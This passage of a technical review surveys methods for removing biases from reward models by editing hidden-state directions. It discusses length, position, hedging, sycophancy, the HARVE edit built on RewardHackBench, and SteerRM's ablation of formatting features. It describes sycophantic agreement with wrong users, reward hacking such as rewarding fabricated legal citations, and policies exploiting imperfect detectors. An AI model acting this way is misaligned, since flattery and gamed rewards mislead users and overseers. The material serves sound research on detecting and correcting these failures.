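| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 8.3 → 6.9 | 7.7 → 7.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 4.5 → 4.6 | 7.3 → 6.0 |

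Only the DeBERTa model improved greatly. It strongly favored the last option, while the other four models favored the first. Its standard deviation on multiple-choice PlausibleQA fell from 26.7 to 2.7, but its free-form gap on MMLU fell only from 19.1 to 18.2.

Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B improved on three of the four multiple-choice collections, Skywork-Qwen-8B on two, and Skywork-Llama-8B on none. Skywork-Llama-8B's better free-form average comes entirely from GSM8K, where the gap fell from 24.3 to 19.1. A few results got worse. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's free-form gap on MMLU rose from 3.3 to 5.5, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's on PlausibleQA rose from 2.2 to 3.3.

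Removing the position directions hardly changed Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's multiple-choice bias, even though one direction held nearly all of the linearly readable information about position. Fein and colleagues used INLP to test whether position was spread over too many directions for a simple projection to remove, training a second linear classifier after removing the first one's direction. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random example with the property above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The first classifier for position reached an AUC of 0.889 and the second only 0.511.

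In the DeBERTa model, by contrast, the first classifier reached only 0.653, but nulling removed most of the multiple-choice bias. So how well a classifier reads a cue from the hidden state poorly predicts how much an edit will help. The effect on the score also depends on w·p. The remaining bias in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B may come from effects that vary between questions and cancel out in the average, so a difference of means can't capture them.

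In that small model, the first length classifier was perfect and the second still reached an AUC of 0.770, so removing a single direction left some length information behind. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the second length classifier fell to 0.509. For hedging, the second classifier was close to chance in all five models, with AUCs from 0.516 to 0.561.

### How far a direction depends on its dataset

The hedging, confidence and position results mostly show how well removing a direction works when the examples used to find it closely resemble those used to test it. The RewardBench 2 tests are harder, and their results are encouraging but mixed. Removing a length direction found using math problems eliminated nearly all of the DeBERTa model's correlation with length on unrelated prompts, but had only small effects on the Skywork models.

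For open-ended writing, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction instead of relying on the math direction. They used it for best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. To build it, they sampled 64 answers to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. These pairs resemble the answers that the reward model will score, but if the longest answers are also more complete, the direction may mix length with completeness. Rewriting a fixed solution avoids much of that problem but introduces the rewriter's habits. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues reserve a separate coordinate for changes common to all their rewrites, so that these changes don't end up in the direction for a named cue.

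The length bias may change sign between datasets. The Skywork models penalize verbose solutions on GSM8K, but their scores have a small positive correlation with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. That correlation could come from a bias toward length, or from longer answers to open-ended requests often being better. Either way, removing a direction to correct the penalty in math may be the wrong correction for essays.

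*BiasReducer* offers a more controlled comparison, although its directions come from covariances and not from differences of means. Liu and colleagues estimated the directions from the same preference data in two ways, using either the hidden states of individual responses or the differences between preferred and rejected responses. They tested single edits to five reward models on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Edits based on individual responses raised accuracy by 15.7 points on average, while those based on differences lowered it by 0.8. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, the gains were 6.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. The reward models and source data were the same, so most of the gap came from the choice of which hidden states to average over.

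A general reason for this comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later paper by some of the same researchers. They define a reward's linear reliance on a set of cues as the coefficients of the linear function of those cues that best fits the reward. For a single cue φ, this is

g = E[φ·r] / E[φ²],

where both averages run over some chosen set of prompts and responses. The value of g therefore belongs to the reward model and the dataset together. Lamparth and colleagues list the linear probes of Fein and colleagues among the methods that this affects.

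Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and subtracts one point per 100 words after that. A developer who measures it on short answers finds a bonus of one point per 100 words and subtracts it. The corrected score is flat for short answers, as intended, but each additional 100 words beyond 300 lowers it by two points instead of one. The developer would miss this error by testing only on more short answers, but it would affect a policy that usually writes long ones.

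## Why agreement with the user is hard to remove

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic reward model gives higher scores to answers that match an opinion stated in the prompt. This bias is harder to correct than a length bias because agreement carries information about accuracy. When the user is right, the correct answer agrees with them.

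When users are usually right, removing a reward model's entire bonus for agreeing with them would be a mistake, because it would ignore what they know. Suppose a question has two possible answers, users who suggest one are right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If the gap between the two answers' scores represents the log-odds that one is correct, the user's suggestion should add log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, to the suggested answer. A reward model that otherwise favors the opposite answer by 3 points should still favor it, while one that favors it by only 0.5 points should side with the user. A bonus of 4 points for agreement would be sycophantic.

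### Agreement with wrong and right users

Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user by adding a sentence of the form "I think the answer is ..." to questions with known answers. Wrong agreement is how often the reward model favors the user's answer when it is incorrect, and right agreement is how often it does so when the answer is correct. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, so a model unaffected by the user's opinion would have 0 percent wrong agreement and 100 percent right agreement.

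| Reward model | Wrong agreement (%) | Right agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of sycophancy. It almost always agrees with a user who is right, but it also agrees with a wrong user on most questions that it would otherwise have ranked correctly. The DeBERTa model, by contrast, stopped favoring the correct answer on 40 percent of the questions it had ranked correctly after a user endorsed that answer. Its agreement with wrong users may therefore come largely from instability, with almost any change to the prompt altering its ranking.

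### Removing the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues then applied the edit that had worked for hedging. Each of their contrast pairs contained one answer that repeated the user's suggestion and one that gave a different answer, so the direction represents agreement in general.

The table averages their results over the four question collections. Wrong agreement again covers questions the model had ranked correctly on its own. The last column shows how often a correct suggestion led the model to favor the correct answer on questions it had ranked wrongly.

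| Reward model | Wrong agreement (%) | Corrected by a right user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

The useful correction rate fell more than the wrong agreement rate in every model. The trade-off was worst for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where useful correction fell 54 points and wrong agreement fell 2. No combination of model and collection improved one measure without worsening the other. Both rates fell in 17 of the 20 combinations and both rose in two. In the remaining one, AllenAI-Llama-8B on the math questions, wrong agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and useful correction fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent, perhaps because the edit made the model worse at ranking answers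 to these questions.

Wrong agreement remained between 18 and 64 percent after the edit, so the reward model still didn't score answers independently of the user's opinion. A developer might have accepted the loss of useful correction in exchange for that independence.

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful information in the hidden state. Even if that conclusion is wrong, removing the agreement direction is likely to weaken agreement with users who are right, because the contrast pairs produce a single direction for all agreement. A more selective edit would need a direction that separates agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right.

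### What repeated projection found

Fein and colleagues looked for such a direction by training two successive classifiers with INLP, as they had for position. They propose that a bias is easy to remove if the first classifier does well and the second performs close to chance. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier separates | First classifier | Second classifier |
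|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Answer positions | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Model writing styles | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Wrong and right agreement | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

The low AUCs for agreement suggest that the last hidden state contains no strong linear signal for whether the user is right, so a more selective projection may have little to remove.

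But this evidence has two weaknesses. First, the length classifier detects whether a cue is present, while the agreement classifier has to distinguish justified from unjustified uses of a cue. A comparable length test would separate useful detail from padding, which might be just as hard. Second, the agreement classifier has to work across many different questions, but a reward model only has to compare answers to the same question. It could therefore rank those answers well even if no single threshold worked for all questions.

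The test also does not clearly separate removable biases from resistant ones. Fein and colleagues class position as removable and writing style as resistant, but the AUCs for the two are similar. The failed edit is stronger evidence about agreement than the classifier results are.

### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favor text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each response y to a prompt x, they computed how predictable the text was to a language model m, relative to other models:

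Δsₘ = sₘ(y | x) − median of s(y | x) over the other models,

where s is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. A high value means that the text is unusually typical of m, and not just easy for every model to predict. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this value and the reward over 4,800 responses, using ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

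For each of the five reward models, the correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. The highest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's reward and similarity to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Style could account for roughly 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average and 14 percent at most, estimated by squaring these correlations.

Reward correlates positively with similarity to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in all five reward models, but these correlations don't establish that the reward models are biased, because text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better. Other preferences differ between reward models. For example, similarity to the two Llama 2 models correlates positively with reward in DeBERTa but negatively in all three Skywork models.

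Fein and colleagues argue that editing a single direction cannot remove this sensitivity, because style is mixed with content and its effect depends on the prompt. This is plausible, but they support it with these correlations and the classifiers, not with a failed edit like the one for agreement.

### Subtracting a probe's output

An earlier attempt to remove sycophancy was more successful. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads a reward model's hidden states, to recognize sycophantic responses. They then subtracted its output from the reward:

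R' = R − λS,

where S is the sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A full projection sets the reward head's weight on a direction to zero, while a penalty subtracts a chosen amount from that weight. If the probe read the last hidden state and the head gave sycophancy a weight of 0.5, a penalty of 0.8 would change that weight to −0.3. If the original weight were −0.2, the penalty would make it −1.0, while a projection would raise it to zero and remove a useful deterrent. A penalty can therefore discourage sycophancy even when the original weight was zero or negative, but having to choose the amount makes it easier to overcorrect.

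The probe also takes its input from a different part of the network. Papadatos and Freedman used layer 16, near the middle, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of an open-ended response. Probes at that layer classified 94 percent of held-out examples correctly. Because the later layers are nonlinear, this penalty can use information that is no longer easy to extract from the last hidden state.

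The penalty was tested on feedback about poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem after the user said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is how often the feedback was more positive when the user liked the poem than when they gave no opinion, minus how often it was more positive when they disliked the poem than when they gave no opinion. For Starling-LM, a policy trained with reinforcement learning, these rates were 70 and 7 percent, a gap of 63 points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

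On 300 poems, best-of-N selection with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the gap as N increased to 32. Selection with the penalized reward narrowed it. In a test on 100 poems, selection with another reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap even without a penalty, and adding the penalty narrowed it further. A full projection would probably not narrow it further, because it removes a preference against sycophancy along with a preference for it.

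Papadatos and Freedman used a large penalty, setting λ so that the penalty's standard deviation among responses to the same poem averaged 0.75 times the reward's. If the two were uncorrelated, the new score would have a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8, with the original reward. That leaves considerable room for the selected feedback to get worse, but they measured only how positive it was, not how good.

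Penalizing sycophancy could also favor longer responses, even if the probe has learned nothing about length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt.

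### Whether the two results conflict

The poem test can't show whether the penalty also applies to agreement with users who are right, because feedback on a poem has no correct answer. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on questions of opinion gave any agreement a positive sycophancy score, so they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative. There, they labeled a response sycophantic only when both the user and the response were wrong.

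However, these questions supplied only 100 of the 398 examples used to train and test the probe, and the reported accuracy combines all four kinds of example. The best-of-N tests include no factual questions. The study therefore supports the claim that a penalty can make feedback depend less on the user's taste. Its results don't conflict with those of Fein and colleagues, who tested whether an edit could reduce agreement with false claims without losing agreement with true ones.

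Research on models that generate text suggests that a middle layer may be a better place to separate agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed a direction for each kind of agreement on arithmetic and simple factual questions. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two directions were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. If reward models follow the same pattern, an edit at the last hidden state comes after the layers where the two are easiest to separate.

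Vennemeyer and colleagues could also change one kind of agreement without much effect on the other. Adding the wrong-agreement direction to the model's hidden states changed how often it agreed with wrong users by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers. The largest change in any other behavior they tracked averaged 1.0 point. The separation was weaker on harder questions based on common misconceptions.

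The choice of contrast matters as well as the layer. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) used a direction for agreement in general, as Fein and colleagues had, in the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He asked the model about both sides of each topic, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether it is round. The model's rates of sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements were similar at the start. Pushing the hidden states toward disagreement reduced the first by 89 percent and the second by 14 percent.

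That apparently good trade-off depended on the prompt. Buchan made the model sycophantic by telling it to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with both sides of those topics only 5 percent of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. The edit still reduced its agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent, even at half the earlier strength. The hidden states for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with true statements occupied different subspaces, but the direction overlapped with both about equally.

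A correction that spares right users has to depend on whether the user is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the smallest such penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. It applies only to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and only to answers that endorse the belief:

λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

β sets how strongly training discourages moving away from the starting model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over that model's agreeing and correcting answers. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 2 and every correcting answer scores 1, the penalty is one point. If correcting answers already score higher, the penalty is zero.

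The right penalty for agreement varies between prompts. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

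Shapira and colleagues also derive a simpler version with one penalty for all false-belief prompts, and cite the poem results as empirical support for it. That support is limited because the poem prompts contain no false beliefs, and the probe's penalty doesn't separately check whether the user is right. They have not tested their own correction in training. It would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and they warn that a policy trained against an imperfect agreement detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

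## Editing the reward head against several failure patterns at once

*HARVE* ("hacking-aware reward-head vector editing") starts from the mistakes of a particular reward model, rather than from a cue that researchers named in advance, as the edits for length, hedging and agreement did. Liu and colleagues find the kinds of flawed answer that the model most often overrates, compute a direction for each, and remove all of these directions from the reward head in one edit. They tried this on eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

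### RewardHackBench

To find the mistakes, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that covers 13 failure patterns. Each pair has a sound and a flawed answer to the same question. Eight of the patterns, with 784 pairs, belong to a category they call professional domains, which in practice covers law. One question concerns a tenant who withheld rent over mold and unreliable heating. The sound answer sets out the available defenses, and the flawed one gives much the same advice but cites a fabricated court case.

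The table lists the eight legal patterns. The last column shows how many reward models had each pattern among their three or four worst.

| Pattern | What the flawed answer does | Pairs | Models (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites fabricated case law | 89 | 2 |
| Legalese padding | Gives the same holding in heavier jargon | 99 | 2 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 96 | 7 |
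| Missing elements | Omits one part of a legal test | 100 | 8 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 | 0 |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning toward the outcome the user wants | 100 | 2 |
| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 100 | 2 |
| Hedge stripping | Deletes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 100 | 8 |

The other five patterns, with 419 pairs, come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether evaluators notice when an answer does not follow the instructions. They include fluent answers to a slightly different question and confident answers with factual errors. Liu and colleagues used these pairs only for testing.

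In the legal pairs, the flawed answer has on average 1.01 times as many words as the sound one, so word count can't explain much of the models' preference. The lengths match less closely in tokens, which a reward model takes as input. In the citation-inflation pairs used to compute directions, the flawed answers were 28 to 43 tokens longer on average, depending on the reward model, probably because a legal citation breaks into many tokens. The two answers differed by more than five tokens in every one of those pairs.

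The unedited models did well on most patterns and badly on a few. On its own worst patterns, the average model scored the sound answer higher in 62 percent of test pairs, compared with 90 percent on the rest. For GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, the figure on its worst patterns was only 46 percent, slightly below chance. The models had the most difficulty with hedge stripping. In the 20 pairs set aside for finding its direction, the eight models scored the overconfident version higher 63 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues also measured a penalty on hedged answers, but the hedges deleted here were ones that a careful lawyer would have kept.

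### From mistakes to an edit

*HARVE* begins by scoring 157 legal training pairs, roughly 20 per pattern, with the unedited reward model. The three or four patterns with the lowest accuracy become that model's targets. Within each target, Liu and colleagues keep only the "fooled" pairs, meaning those in which the model scored the flawed answer higher. They average the change in the last hidden state from the sound answer to the flawed one:

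vₖ = average of (h_flawed − h_sound) over the fooled pairs of pattern k.

Singular value decomposition combines the three or four directions, and the edit subtracts α times the reward head's component in their span.

Each direction is computed from only about nine fooled pairs on average, and four of the 31 come from just three. The hidden states have between 1,024 and 6,144 dimensions, so an average over three pairs will also contain much of whatever else those three answers had in common.

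### Why the filter matters

Keeping only the fooled pairs determines whether the edit removes a reward for the flaw or a penalty on it. Without this filter, the average cosine between the directions and the reward head was close to zero, but for some patterns it was strongly negative. For safety disclaimers in the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, it was −0.54, so the head already penalized the flaw on average and the edit would have removed that penalty. With the filter, this cosine became +0.28, and the average over all directions rose to +0.24.

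Liu and colleagues take this rise as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but some of it follows automatically from how the pairs are selected. A pair counts as fooled exactly when w·(h_flawed − h_sound) is positive, so the average difference over fooled pairs must also have a positive cosine with w, even if the pairs have nothing else in common. If the differences were pure noise, spread evenly over 100 dimensions, averaging ten that happened to point toward w would give a cosine of about 0.25. Over 1,024 dimensions, it would be about 0.08. Hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figure for noise could fall inside or outside this range. The edit's improvement in accuracy on new pairs is better evidence that the directions capture something real.

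The cosine between a direction and the head also shows how much of the head an edit removes. In the small InternLM2 model, the direction for user-aligned reasoning, computed from ten pairs, had a cosine of 0.68 with the head, so it accounts for almost half of the head's squared length (0.68² ≈ 0.46). In RM-Mistral-7B, no single direction accounts for more than about 2 percent.

### Strengths above 1

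For every direction in the span, the edited head satisfies

w'·vₖ = (1 − α)(w·vₖ).

At α = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the model ignores the direction and the flawed and sound answers in the fooled pairs get equal scores on average. With an average gap of zero, the model may still misrank about half of these pairs.

Liu and colleagues selected strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, all of which turn the former bonus into a penalty. If hedge stripping used to add one point to an answer, it now subtracts half a point at α = 1.5 and one and a half points at α = 2.5. At these settings, *HARVE* is more like subtracting a small classifier, fitted to labeled mistakes, from the reward than like erasing a concept. In this respect it resembles the sycophancy penalty of Papadatos and Freedman more than the projections of Fein and colleagues.

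A penalty can also make the model misjudge pairs it used to rank correctly. In some pairs, the sound answer lies further along the removed directions than the flawed one, and the original bonus for those directions helped it score higher. Setting α above 1 turns that bonus into a penalty. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0 to 3, accuracy on RewardHackBench generally rose at first, but high values could lower accuracy on either that benchmark or RM-Bench.

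### Results for eight reward models

*HARVE* raised accuracy on the target patterns in all eight models. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B improved most, by 32.3 points, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B improved least, by 10.5. The paper's summary figures don't match its results table, which is the better guide because it gives scores for each model.

| Measure | According to the text | According to the results table |
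|---|---|---|
| Mean gain on target patterns | 21.1 points | about 24 points |
| Mean gain on RM-Bench Hard | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Accuracy on other patterns | Rises for all eight models | Falls for three of the eight |

The first two discrepancies make the method look worse in the text than in the table, so they are probably left over from an earlier draft. The third changes the conclusion, because a method that improves accuracy on its targets and never lowers it elsewhere would be safe to apply by default, whereas one that lowers it elsewhere in three of eight models needs checking each time. Accuracy also fell by about 1.1 points on average for LLMBar's style-over-substance patterns, in which polish hides an error, even though *HARVE* had learned from polished errors in law.

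Liu and colleagues compared the edit with two versions of each model fine-tuned using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices added to a network's layers. They trained both versions on the same 157 legal pairs, adding 471 general preference pairs for one and 785 for the other to preserve the model's other abilities. *HARVE* beat both versions on the target patterns in every model. Its average lead over the stronger version was 13.7 points, according to the text. Fine-tuning sometimes did better on individual patterns outside the targets.

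The setup of the comparison somewhat favors *HARVE*. Fine-tuning made three passes over a small set of pairs in batches of 16, which comes to roughly 118 or 177 updates. It used a low learning rate and kept the reward head frozen. It also covered all eight legal patterns, while *HARVE* targeted the worst ones and had its strength tuned separately for each model. The result is good evidence that editing the head works better than a light round of fine-tuning with 157 pairs, but it doesn't show which method is better with thousands.

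### RM-Bench as a check

RM-Bench covers chat, code, math and safety, so an improvement there would suggest that the directions found in legal answers generalize beyond law. The largest gain was 20.65 points, for RM-Mistral-7B. If the mean gain is 5.3 points, the other seven models gained about 3 points on average.

However, it is unclear whether RM-Bench was a held-out test. According to the main text, Liu and colleagues chose α for each model by maximizing accuracy on the target patterns while balancing performance on RM-Bench. According to an appendix, they chose it using only 79 development pairs from RewardHackBench, and the RM-Bench results are out of sample. If the main text is right, they rejected any value of α that seriously harmed RM-Bench performance before reporting the results, so the finding that *HARVE* preserves performance there is partly a product of the selection. The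 gains are less doubtful, because choosing a single number per model can't easily produce a 20-point improvement, though it could account for some of the smaller ones.

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues used only the Hard split, where the better answer has the plainer style. Gains on this split can be offset by losses on the Easy split. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found this in *Patterning in Practice* when they reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to reduce its bias toward style and then retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard split but fell by 14.0 on the Easy split, and the overall score barely changed (−0.4). The new model relied less on style but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second weighting raised accuracy on the Hard split by 10.2 points, lowered it on the Easy split by 5.6 and improved the overall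 score by 1.7.

A Hard score alone can't distinguish these two outcomes from each other or from a model that has begun to penalize detail and formatting. *HARVE* could plausibly produce such a model, because its strengths above 1 are designed to reverse the head's preferences.

### Style and everything else

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their failure directions all reflected only a general preference for polished answers. For each reward model, they computed a style direction from sound answers to the non-target questions by subtracting the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. They then split each failure direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it.

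The cosine between the failure directions and the style direction averaged 0.40, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. The table shows the change in accuracy on the target patterns, in percentage points, after removing the style direction alone, the remainders alone, or the whole failure directions.

| Reward model | Unedited accuracy (%) | Style alone | Remainder alone | Whole direction |
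|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 52.2 | −4.0 | +6.0 | +27.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 58.9 | −15.4 | +3.9 | +19.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | +8.6 | +2.8 | +27.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +10.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 68.0 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +13.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 58.2 | −2.1 | +7.7 | +13.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +12.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 73.3 | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 |
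| Mean | 62.0 | −0.8 | +5.3 | +16.7 |

The average for removing style alone combines opposite effects. Removing the style direction raised GRM-Llama-3.2's score by 8.6 points but lowered the small InternLM2 model's by 15.4 points on the target patterns and 11.2 on the others. The direction comes from the difference between long and short answers that are both sound, and the long ones may be more thorough. In the InternLM2 model, it probably carried a good deal of legitimate information about quality.

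Using the whole direction raised accuracy by 16.7 points, far more than the combined gains from its two parts. Liu and colleagues call this super-additive and conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But the reward head is linear, and a linear head can produce the same pattern without any interaction, because accuracy changes only when the score gap between two responses crosses zero.

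Suppose the reward head gives a weight of 1 to style and 1 to a specific flaw, and the failure direction has components of 0.6 along style and 0.8 along the flaw. A flawed answer one unit along this direction gains 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 points. The sound answer has a 0.5-point advantage from its other qualities, so it loses by 0.9. Removing the style component alone cuts this deficit to 0.3, and removing the flaw component alone cuts it to 0.1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly in both cases, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing the whole direction cancels all 1.4 points, and the sound answer wins by 0.5. Each component adds to the score separately, but accuracy improves only when both are removed.

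### Whether the failures share one structure

The decomposition rules out the simplest account, in which every failure comes from the reward model overvaluing polish, because removing the style direction did not fix most of the errors. The overlap is also too small for a single cause, since two directions that each have a cosine of 0.40 with style and are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of only 0.16 with each other.

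A more direct test is how well an edit works on patterns it was not built from. In the decomposition experiment, removing the whole directions corrected a net 44 percent of the errors on target patterns (16.7 of 38 points) and 22 percent of those on the other patterns (2.1 of 9.6 points). So there is some overlap, but an edit is only about half as effective outside its targets. The main results are even less favorable, with three models getting worse.

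*BiasReducer*, by three of the same researchers and two others, tests a different set of cues. Liu and colleagues prepare a separate edit for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each edit, they choose the strength that changes scores most while lowering accuracy by at most two points on 13,172 held-out preference pairs, which avoids tuning on the test benchmark. For a new dataset, they rank the edits by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking uses the dataset's responses but not its preference labels. One version of the method applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four.

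The single edit improved scores by an average of 6.2 points on RM-Bench Hard, 15.7 on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred, and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, a collection of superficial biases. Combining edits raised these gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, so one well-chosen direction provided between 74 and 88 percent of the benefit. Perhaps a single cue dominates each dataset, or directions with different names are largely the same.

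The directions for different failures seem to overlap partially. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best-performing edit on RM-Bench Hard was the one for sycophancy, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so the sycophancy direction must also capture something about length or formatting. However, the sycophancy edit lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same split by 0.7 points. The overlap therefore seems to depend on the reward model, so the directions have to be estimated separately for each one.

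When directions overlap, the order of the edits also matters. *BiasReducer* applies its edits in sequence, each to the head produced by the previous edit. In the earlier example, the head is (1, 0.5) and the directions are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first direction gives (1, 0). Removing the second from that gives (0.64, −0.48), which penalizes length even though the first edit had set the length weight to zero. *HARVE* avoids this by removing the whole span at once, but that erases everything the span contains.

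Fein and colleagues failed to remove sycophancy, and the gain on user-aligned reasoning doesn't show that it can be removed. In every user-aligned reasoning pair, the answer that favors the user is the flawed one, so a head that penalized all agreement with the user would do well. RewardHackBench has no matching pairs in which the user is right.

Liu and colleagues did not use any model edited with *HARVE* to select a policy's answers or to train a policy. Such tests matter more for *HARVE* than for a plain projection because it uses strengths above 1. A linear penalty for removing hedges is also an unlimited bonus for adding them. In a fixed pair of answers, this bonus can only help the more careful one. But a policy in training writes its own answers, so it could keep increasing its reward by qualifying every sentence.

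## Switching off sparse features that respond to formatting

A reward model's last hidden state already mixes formatting with length and quality. Sparse autoencoders allow edits much earlier in the network, close to the layers that detect a heading or a pair of asterisks. The approach grew out of informal experiments posted on online forums. In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tuned Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with RLHF and then trained autoencoders on them. They asked GPT-4 to describe the features but did not switch any off. In a model tuned to write positive film reviews, 21 of 50 descriptions concerned opinions about films, compared with 13 before tuning.

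Researchers took that step in 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). They ablated features, setting their activations to zero, to see what changed. Ablating a feature that responded to "know" after "I don't" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the competing answer's score unchanged. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score, and ablating four related features usually removed only part of that increase. These tests showed that single features can change a score, but they covered only a handful of short prompts, so they didn't show that ablating such features makes a reward model more accurate.

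### How SteerRM finds formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun and colleagues turned feature ablation into a correction method and tested it on RM-Bench. To create contrast pairs, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to write an answer in Markdown, then a copy that kept every word and dropped only the Markdown symbols. After filtering, they had 500 pairs, divided equally among code, math, reasoning and general chat. In one pair, about planning a surprise party, the first version has a heading and a bulleted list with phrases in bold. The second gives the same tips in plain text but omits the heading's words, so the two versions do not always differ in markup alone.

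They did not train their own autoencoders. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, from which their six main reward models descend. Each layer of this model has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and the SAE for that layer has 131,072 features. For each pair i and feature j, Sun and colleagues averaged the feature's activation over all the tokens in each version and took the difference:

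d_ij = z_j(Markdown version) − z_j(plain version).

They then ranked the features by what they call a strength-stability score:

score_j = μ_j / (σ_j + ε).

Here μ_j is the average of d_ij over the 500 pairs and σ_j is its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features and layers. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4 scores about 2, while one with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1 scores about 3, so a small but consistent response to Markdown can outrank a large, erratic one. When a feature's response hardly varies, as with features that rarely activate, ε makes up most of the denominator, so the choice of ε affects how highly the feature ranks.

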